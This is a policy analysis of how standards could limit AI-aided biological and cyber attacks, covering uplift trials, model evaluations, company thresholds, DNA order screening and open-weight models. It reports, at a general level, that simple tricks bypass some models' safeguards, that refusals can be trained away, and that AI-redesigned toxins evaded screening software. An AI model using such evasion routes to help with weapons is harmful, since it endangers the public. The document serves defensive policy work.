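Safeguards against biological weapons are a natural first task for a standards body because governments share an interest in stopping bioterrorism. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through its developer's or a provider's servers. If a few people ask a hosted model for help starting an epidemic, the company running it can refuse to answer, close their account and alert the police. A standard could require companies to take these steps reliably.

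A standard for these safeguards would do much less against a state weapons programme than against a lone attacker, because a state programme has its own laboratories and specialists. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that makes the same distinction, arguing that governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials but mostly have to deter a state.

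### From intention to release

A group planning a biological attack has to choose a disease-causing agent, obtain or build it, produce it in a usable form and release it, all without getting caught. An AI model can help most with the reading and thinking this involves, such as summarising scientific papers, comparing plans, explaining an unfamiliar method and suggesting why an experiment has failed.

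The group still needs equipment, supplies and a place to work, and some suppliers of synthetic DNA check what their customers order. It also needs manual skill and other tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down, such as how to keep cells free of contamination or notice that they look unhealthy. And it needs luck, because a batch can fail, a member can talk, or the agent can spread less easily than expected. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had money and trained scientists, and it tried to make biological weapons but killed nobody with them.

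An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chances multiply. A group with a one-in-five chance of getting through each of five stages would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. If AI doubled the group's chances at two of the stages, it would succeed about once in 800. Real stages are not independent and nobody knows the true figures, but modest help at a few stages could matter. However, a single stage where AI is no use could keep the overall risk low.

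Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help. The comparison matters because textbooks, search engines and videos already explain a lot of biology.

### Tests of what models know

The best-known test in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and co-authors published in 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists statements, and the candidate has to pick all the correct ones.

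Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent in 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 per cent for the model that OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the VCT, ran the test with OpenAI's biology filters switched off and left out any questions that the model refused. The score therefore reflects what the model knows, which may be much more than a member of the public could get out of it.

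The VCT also can't show whether an untrained person could use the answers. Experts wrote its questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes closer to real use. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The study compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds worked on programming tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, but none of the tasks included laboratory work.

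### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI help in a physical laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

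The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received training in the laboratory techniques. The models ran without the filters that companies put on their public versions, so the trial measured how much a model could help if its safeguards failed completely.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Too few people succeeded to tell whether AI made a difference. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, and also with AI raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

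Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main results were uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it suggests that AI models from mid-2025 did not transform what a novice could do. An earlier laboratory trial, by Romero-Severson and co-authors in 2025, also found no significant effect, but it had only ten participants.

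Models that outscore virologists on written tests gave novices little help in the 2025 trial, perhaps because the novices lacked manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second explanation in the participants' chat logs and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join before they started the laboratory work. A model ought to be good at this kind of planning. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this point as choosing correctly, because the right pieces were among those they asked for. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces each person had used, and found that only 29 had used the right pieces and a method that would work. Of those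 29, 12 succeeded.

About a fifth of the people with a workable plan carried it out on the original count, and 41 per cent did on the new count. People who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory, so correct advice might not have raised everyone else to the same rate. But bad advice from the models clearly caused some of the failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find greater uplift.

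### What trained biologists gain

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review involving about 30 countries, found that several companies had added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons (quoted in Intelligibberish, *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning*, 2026). This finding does not mean that anyone had shown the models to provide such help.

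More recent evidence comes from system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists gave it a median score of 2, which means it would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading expert.

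Anthropic also set up a defensive exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise suggests that AI can bring a general biologist close to a specialist's level at planning such a defence, though five teams are too few to prove much.

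The testers also found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Trained biologists may therefore gain more than novices from the same model. No published laboratory trial seems to test this.

A similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November showed a modest improvement. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Even so, no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

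OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to look for dangerous ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They found it weak at coming up with new threats, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has likewise found that models are getting better at answering biology questions but still struggle to design a complete working piece of DNA, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

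### How seriously to take the threat

Sceptics have a reasonable case. The participants in the 2025 trial had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, and about 94 per cent of them still failed to complete the core tasks. A real group would have to obtain these itself and work in secret. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters also overestimated AI's help, expecting 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

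MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reported that many scientists think existing controls are sufficient. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether AI companies' warnings about threats to humanity were partly a way to promote their products before selling shares. She suspected that the truth was somewhere in the middle.

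These points are evidence against the idea that a chatbot can already enable anyone to carry out a biological attack, but they are weaker reasons not to take precautions. The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and it didn't measure how much models help trained biologists, who start much closer to success. The harm from one successful attack could also be enormous. If a group had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add 400 expected deaths. Filters on a hosted model are a small burden by comparison, provided they don't hinder too much useful research.

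### What a standard could require

A standard for hosted models could start with a common evaluation. Every developer would have its most capable models tested before release with the safeguards switched off, because testing the public version would not separate a model's capabilities from the effect of its safeguards. The evaluation might combine written questions, longer computer-based tasks and sessions with expert users. Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release, but an occasional trial would show whether the quicker tests still predict how much a model helps with laboratory work.

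The standard would then need a capability threshold, a level of tested ability above which stricter safeguards are required. The evidence on uplift supports a cautious threshold. Strict safeguards could apply to any model that performs well on the tests unless its developer can show that it gives novices no meaningful help. Waiting for proof of uplift would require a larger trial than the one in 2025, and developers would probably have replaced the tested models before the results were ready.

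Companies rely mainly on filters to keep dangerous information from users. These are typically classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check questions and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, the company's system sends flagged questions to a less capable model, which happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. Companies can also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, so that it still declines if somebody gets past the filters.

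A standard could set a pass mark for both layers. For example, an assessor might send 1,000 disguised requests for dangerous help and fail any product that answered more than five. The assessor would also need to send 1,000 ordinary questions from biology students and limit how many the product could refuse, because a filter that blocked everything would pass the first test. (These figures are illustrative.) Blocking too much is a real problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the model's safeguards to reduce false alarms, so that they blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests. The company continued to bar sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

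Some scientists need answers to those sensitive questions, so the standard should also cover customer checks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. OpenAI also limits access to its specialist biology model, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). A common standard could specify what proof of identity and purpose an applicant must provide, who within the organisation may then use the model, and how long approval lasts. Otherwise, an applicant that one company had rejected could try another.

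All these safeguards depend on keeping the model on the company's servers. Someone who stole its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, could run it without any filters. The standard would therefore have to cover information security, for example by limiting which employees can copy the weights and requiring regular break-in tests by outside specialists.

Companies should also have to report serious attempts at misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic published details of five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company acted voluntarily, with no legal safeguards in place. A reporting rule could specify which cases companies must report to their governments and how quickly. It could also let developers warn one another about suspicious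 customers, with some protection for legitimate researchers.

### The thresholds companies already use

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two biological thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 and OpenAI calls High and Critical. OpenAI's definitions below come from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known weapons with catastrophic potential | The model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats |
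| Higher threshold | The model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | The model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human help |
| Position in late 2026 | Treats its leading models as past the lower threshold but not the higher one | Rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as High |

The lower thresholds look similar, and both companies have applied theirs without waiting for proof. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the product as High without definitive evidence that it met the definition. Anthropic likewise says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 has passed CB-1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the High rating for both GPT-6.2 models.

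One difference between the definitions is the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots, while Anthropic's definition does not name a baseline. The choice could matter a great deal if, for example, ten models already give a novice considerable help and a company releases an eleventh that is slightly better. The new model provides a lot of uplift over the 2021 tools but hardly any over the other ten models. If every developer compared new models with existing ones, models could become steadily more dangerous without any single release appearing to matter. A standard should specify the baseline, and the 2021 tools are the safer choice.

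The higher thresholds differ more. A model that let an expert work five times faster, but could not replace a specialist the expert lacked, might count as Critical for OpenAI without reaching Anthropic's CB-2. OpenAI's definition also covers a model that can run a laboratory without people. OpenAI commissioned a test of GPT-6.2 Astra in which the model carried out weeks of work in a simulated laboratory, using harmless organisms. According to the passage Turner quotes, however, OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

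Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but wants the company to say what kind of higher score would have changed its decision. *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, says the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic then updated its threshold for new weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

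This flexibility makes sense because no single score captures the risk, and a company that learns more about a danger ought to revise its rules. But the flexibility is harder to defend when the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether it needs stricter safeguards. A standards body could allow expert judgement but give the final decision to people with no stake in the release. It could also require a developer to state in advance which results would lead to stricter safeguards.

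### Why this case suits a standard

Only a few companies host the most capable models, and a would-be attacker has to get past their safeguards to misuse those models. Assessors could measure how many dangerous requests get through a company's filters and test whether a known method of bypassing its safeguards still works. They could do this without first settling how likely an attack is.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that outsiders can do some of this quickly. SecureBio received access to the unreleased model on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. With the biology filters turned off, the model had refused only about 2 per cent of requests in a test of whether it would help users evade DNA order screening. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and SecureBio sent its final report on 13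 November, four days before the launch.

The public would still have had some protection, because the versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout. But someone might have bypassed the filters, or had them switched off as a trusted customer. OpenAI chose to provide the access and fix the problem. A binding standard would have required it to do both before releasing the model.

Companies also have a commercial reason to want common rules. A developer that filters too strictly may lose biologists to a competitor with looser safeguards, even if both companies would rather be careful. If everyone had to meet the same standard, neither would lose customers for being careful. Agreeing on safeguards is therefore much closer to a coordination problem than agreeing to stop building more capable models would be.

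Anthropic already uses its two biological thresholds in the framework it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. An international standard could replace each company's own definitions in such frameworks, and regulators in certified countries could then enforce the standard. A company that hosts its model and sells it as a service could also lose access to customers in those countries if it failed an assessment, which would be a serious threat to its business.

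The standard would have to cover every company that hosts a sufficiently capable model, including cloud providers that host other developers' models. If nine hosted models had excellent filters and a tenth of similar ability had none, a group seeking a biological weapon would use the tenth. The standard would do little about someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

### Secret questions and ageing tests

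Publishing a complete set of test questions about making biological weapons would be unwise, even though publishing a standard normally lets anyone see what it requires and repeat the tests. The questions would be useful to an attacker, and developers could train their models on them or teach the models to refuse only those questions. OpenAI withheld its pandemic scientists' findings from publication because the details could have drawn attention to harmful ideas.

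A standards body could publish the test method, scoring rules and pass marks, while a few secure institutes, most obviously government AI safety institutes, kept the questions secret. But a Chinese developer might not trust a secret test run by Americans, and an American developer might not want to show its model to a Chinese laboratory. Countries could instead run their own tests using a common method and compare results on harmless sample questions, though they would still have to trust that each other's secret questions were equally difficult.

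Even a familiar test can give different scores depending on how assessors run it. On Anthropic's old version of the VCT, Opus 5 scored 59 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 56, but on the updated version Opus 5 scored 55 and Mythos 5 scored 59. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences unimportant for its risk assessment, but if a certificate had required 57 per cent, only Opus 5 would have passed on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the new one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the questions that do not need images, which are 107 of the 279. A standard would have to specify exactly which version to use.

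Tests also stop being useful as models improve. The best models now score nearly three times as high as the experts on the VCT, so a gain of a few more points is little evidence of whether the danger has grown. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two longer virology tasks, above the company's mark of 0.80 for each. Anthropic plans to drop another of its tests, on evading DNA order screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in reality. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May 2026.

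Safeguard requirements will probably go out of date more slowly than tests of knowledge. A rule that a product must resist skilled attempts to extract dangerous information makes sense however much the model knows, although assessors will need new techniques each year. The standards body could give every capability test an expiry date, after which a pass no longer counts, and pay virologists to start writing the replacement well before then. If a test expired with no replacement ready, the strict safeguards would stay in force.

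## Biological weapons: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Safeguards on a hosted model cannot stop an attacker who uses a downloaded model, or no AI at all. Such an attacker would usually still need DNA, and the simplest way to get it is to order it. DNA synthesis companies receive a genetic sequence from a customer, build the matching DNA and mail it. If a company checks what the sequence is and who is ordering it, it can block a dangerous order without knowing how the customer planned the attack.

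The price of DNA is no longer much of a barrier. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a US think tank, puts the cost of the same material today at less than $1,000.

Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the paper. With research partners, they compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where somebody could intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Unlike an order for petri dishes, an order for DNA can hint at what the buyer intends, for example if it contains part of the smallpox genome. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen also uses synthetic DNA, and long, accurate strands are hard to make at home. Only about 200 companies worldwide sell DNA as long as a gene.

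### Checking the order and the customer

A supplier's software first compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing in it. If an order does match, the supplier has to find out whether the customer has a good reason for wanting the DNA, as a vaccine researcher might.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss-based organisation launched in 2024, has written forms for screening customers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (2026) describes a short form for identifying each new customer and a longer one for orders that contain a worrying sequence. The longer form asks for evidence that the customer and the intended use are legitimate. IBBIS also gives suppliers step-by-step guidance on judging the answers.

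If a university virologist orders a gene from a dangerous virus, the supplier might look up her publications and ask her university's biosafety officer to confirm the project before shipping the DNA. If the same order came from a rented office with no laboratory, the supplier could refuse it and tell the police. Not every supplier makes these checks. The IFP paper reports that its authors ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome and received it at their shared office without being asked any questions.

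Checking sequences costs very little because IBBIS and SecureDNA give away screening software. SecureDNA's system compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Customers can therefore keep their designs secret, and nobody can search the database for a list of dangerous sequences. Checking customers is slower and more expensive. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. For comparison, a typical gene order costs between $70 and $210.

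### The ISO standard and the industry's own rules

In March 2024, ISO published ISO 20688-2, a standard for gene synthesis. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard to cover the screening of DNA orders. ISO wrote the standard for biotechnology companies, but it already covers a step that an AI-assisted biological attack would probably have to pass through.

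ISO's *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 2* (2024) is mostly about quality, such as the purity of the DNA and whether the sequence is correct. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under its heading on biological risk, it recommends that suppliers screen sequences against a list of pathogens and toxins, and that they have a procedure for checking customers who order sequences of concern. It does require suppliers to protect their customers' data. A separate section on biosecurity covers the screening mechanism.

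The standard loosely defines a "sequence of concern" as any sequence of at least 50 base pairs (the "letters" of double-stranded DNA) that encodes a biological function or makes something more toxic or better at causing disease. Read literally, the biological function criterion would include nearly every gene. Two suppliers could therefore interpret the definition differently and both follow the standard while using very different databases. An industry-backed group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk to help settle which ones are of concern, but IFP found in June 2026 that no government had issued a sufficiently detailed list.

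ISO began to fill the gaps in June 2026, when it registered a proposal for a further part of the standard, on screening. According to ISO's *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 3* (2026), the new part would cover RNA and single-stranded DNA, orders that customers split into pieces, laboratory machines that make DNA, and auditing. It would create no legal obligations and contain no binding list of sequences. The proposal is at the first stage of ISO's process.

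The industry acted before ISO did. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade. They commit to a shared protocol, which AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says closely matches the US government's voluntary guidance.

### How much of the market screens

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has estimated that the consortium's members hold about 80 per cent of the world market. If so, roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. But IBBIS, cited by Zakaria and colleagues, found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers.

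Both figures could be right. A few large companies sell most of the DNA, and hundreds of small ones sell the rest. Some suppliers may also screen without advertising it. Market share is the better measure for estimating how many ordinary orders are screened. But an attacker can choose a supplier, so the number of companies that don't screen matters more for security.

Neither figure shows whether the screening works. Zakaria and colleagues report a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, shipped pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The pieces were enough to reconstruct the genome. A 2025 study reached a similarly bleak conclusion. IFP notes that critics fiercely debated that study's methods, but that several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, support the general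 finding. A consortium member's promise to screen is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a determined attacker.

Suppliers have little commercial reason to screen orders more carefully. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and if someone did, investigators might never trace the DNA to the company that sold it. A supplier that screens carefully pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers to less careful competitors, while everybody shares the benefit.

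### Where screening is compulsory

As of June 2026, governments had not yet put a screening mandate into effect, according to IFP. The United States has since come closest. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring people who receive federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

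According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (single letters of DNA or RNA) to qualify, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The previous US framework relied on suppliers' own word that they complied, but NIST will now test them with disguised orders. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

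A privately funded laboratory can still buy from anyone. A future president could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that the government has not guaranteed. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole US market, and DNA manufacturers support the idea. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter supporting it, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes.

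Other governments are further behind. The entries for the EU, New Zealand and the UK follow what Zakaria and colleagues described in June 2026, and the entry for India comes from *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, published in October.

| Place | Measure | Is screening compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy of November 2026 | For suppliers to federally funded researchers, in full from October 2027 |
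| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | It would be, including for machines that make DNA |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | It would be, with offences for suppliers that do not comply |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | No, although the government has called a mandate a priority |
| India | Export controls only | No, and the controls do not cover domestic orders |

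China matters as much as any of these, because a third of the companies selling gene-length DNA are there, compared with a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. IFP says the leading Chinese suppliers have taken significant steps of their own, but expects that further progress will require sustained work with the Chinese government and industry.

American rules may also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, and recommends aligning American rules with ISO's standards. For example, a German supplier told IFP that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This is a small version of the trade pressure that Trager and colleagues want to use for AI. It worked on a company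 that wanted American business, but would not affect a supplier that sold only to local private customers.

### Whether one careless supplier is enough

By Barrett's weakest-link reasoning, a single supplier that never screens could make everyone else's screening ineffective. IFP disagrees, arguing that if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, they risk arrest with each order, and some will give up or never try.

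Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28 per cent chance of getting the DNA on the first attempt. If half of those who are caught are arrested or give up, and the rest try again, about 44 per cent eventually succeed. If only 20 per cent of suppliers screened, about 90 per cent would eventually succeed. In IFP's more detailed model, too, low coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 or 60 per cent of suppliers screen. The paper's target is 80 per cent by 2030.

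IFP also compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker that let American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. This comparison overstates the benefit of screening. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so they eventually take a car with a tracker, but a biological attacker may need to succeed only once. A terrorist who expects to die may also care less about arrest than a car thief does.

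The argument for partial coverage depends most of all on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. In the example above, an attacker who could identify a supplier that didn't screen would succeed every time, so IFP opposes publishing a list of the suppliers that do. This is a problem for a standards body, because companies normally benefit from a certificate when customers can see that they have it. A certificate for DNA screening would also show attackers which companies to avoid. Unlike a voluntary certificate, a law that covers every supplier in a country mostly solves this problem, because an attacker then has to assume that any company there might check.

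### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, instead of ordinary text. Some, like AlphaFold, predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Others propose new proteins, and a few can design whole genomes. Researchers used a genome model called Evo to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and some of these viruses were different enough from known ones to count as new species.

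These tools are a problem for screening software that looks for similarities to known threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues at Microsoft and partner organisations tested whether AI tools could alter toxic proteins so that they kept their structure but escaped detection. Thousands of the altered versions did. The worst result was for proteins resembling the poison ricin. Up to 100 per cent of these got past the screening methods of two major companies, according to eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

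The researchers then worked with screening developers to update the software and sent the fix to DNA synthesis companies around the world before publishing. The updated software was much better at recognising altered proteins, according to the project's own summary, *The Paraphrase Project*. But in later tests described by Zakaria and colleagues, updated tools varied in how well they recognised AI-altered sequences that had been broken into fragments.

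A protein that evades the screening software may be harmless. IFP reports that a few similarly altered, non-toxic proteins made in a laboratory did not reliably keep their function. For now, an attacker would find it easier to use a supplier that doesn't screen than to redesign a toxin, so persuading more suppliers to screen is more urgent than improving the software. That could change as design tools improve. Screening developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence would do instead of checking whether it resembles a known threat.

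NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype for hiding a mark in AI-designed proteins without damaging their function, so that suppliers could tell where a design came from. This could help suppliers identify legitimate orders more quickly, but an attacker could use a design tool that adds no mark.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order. They are still uncommon and cannot make very long strands, but both limits are likely to ease. Their spread would weaken any system that relies on a few hundred suppliers to screen orders.

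The new US policy tries to build screening into the machines that make DNA. Any benchtop synthesiser that federally funded researchers buy will have to block jobs that a verified screening system has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Manufacturers can add this feature fairly easily now, but modifying thousands of machines later would be much harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that the policy applies only to new machines (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones but does not require them to.

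Short strands pose a similar problem. Up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, and it is harder to tell what a short piece is for. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that someone could try to get around the policy's 50-letter minimum by splitting small orders among several suppliers. SecureDNA can already screen 30-letter strands with few false alarms. Detecting split orders is harder, because competing companies would have to share information about their customers. Early work on a shared clearing house has begun, and a standards body would be a natural place to agree on what companies report to the clearing house and in what format.

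### What this means for an AI standards body

DNA screening does well on most of the five questions. The suppliers are identifiable companies, inspectors can test them with disguised orders, and refusing an order prevents harm. Assessors don't need to know how capable the latest AI model is or settle the debate about how much chatbots help novices. The best place for a standard on biological attacks may therefore be a physical step outside AI.

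Enforcement is the weak point. ISO has had a standard since 2024, free screening software is available, and most large suppliers say they screen orders, but an attacker can still look for a company that doesn't. A voluntary standard has the least effect on such companies, so penalties would have to come from national laws or from purchasing rules like the American one.

An AI standards body could leave DNA suppliers to ISO and national regulators, and require developers of design tools to test, before release, whether a new tool's designs get past current screening software. If any designs did, the developer would privately tell the screening companies and wait while they prepared an update, much as Microsoft's team did voluntarily. This would work for developers willing to delay a release, and for any that a regulator could compel.

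Some attackers would never order synthetic DNA. A state could make its own, and Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Someone who already had a live pathogen could alter it, which is much easier than building one. IFP considers collections of live pathogens about as important to secure as synthetic DNA, and these collections would need separate controls.

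## Models anyone can download, and large cyberattacks

Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down electricity companies and demand a ransom for restoring the power. If the gang plans its attack with a hosted model, the company running the model can spot the pattern in the gang's requests, refuse to help and close the account. But anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model, so the gang can use one to do the same work on its own computers without the developer knowing.

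Rules about how people use a model therefore become mostly ineffective once its weights are public. The developer's decision to release the weights is the last one a standards body could influence.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Developers often train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimates that removing the model's refusals would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

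An attacker may not need to retrain GLM-5.3 to misuse it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they report that the same tricks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, would help develop attacks despite its safeguards.

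Licences cannot replace safeguards. *Beyond the Binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited this. It also cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to a new task.

Recalling a model would not work either, because a gang that wanted to keep its copy could ignore the recall. Even law-abiding companies could need months to comply, as the House committees' investigation of American companies suggests. Airbnb uses customised Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing just one of them, which is part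 of a larger system, could take six months. The committees add that people can rename a model and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from. A company may therefore not know that it is using a recalled model.

### Whether criminals could cause a catastrophe

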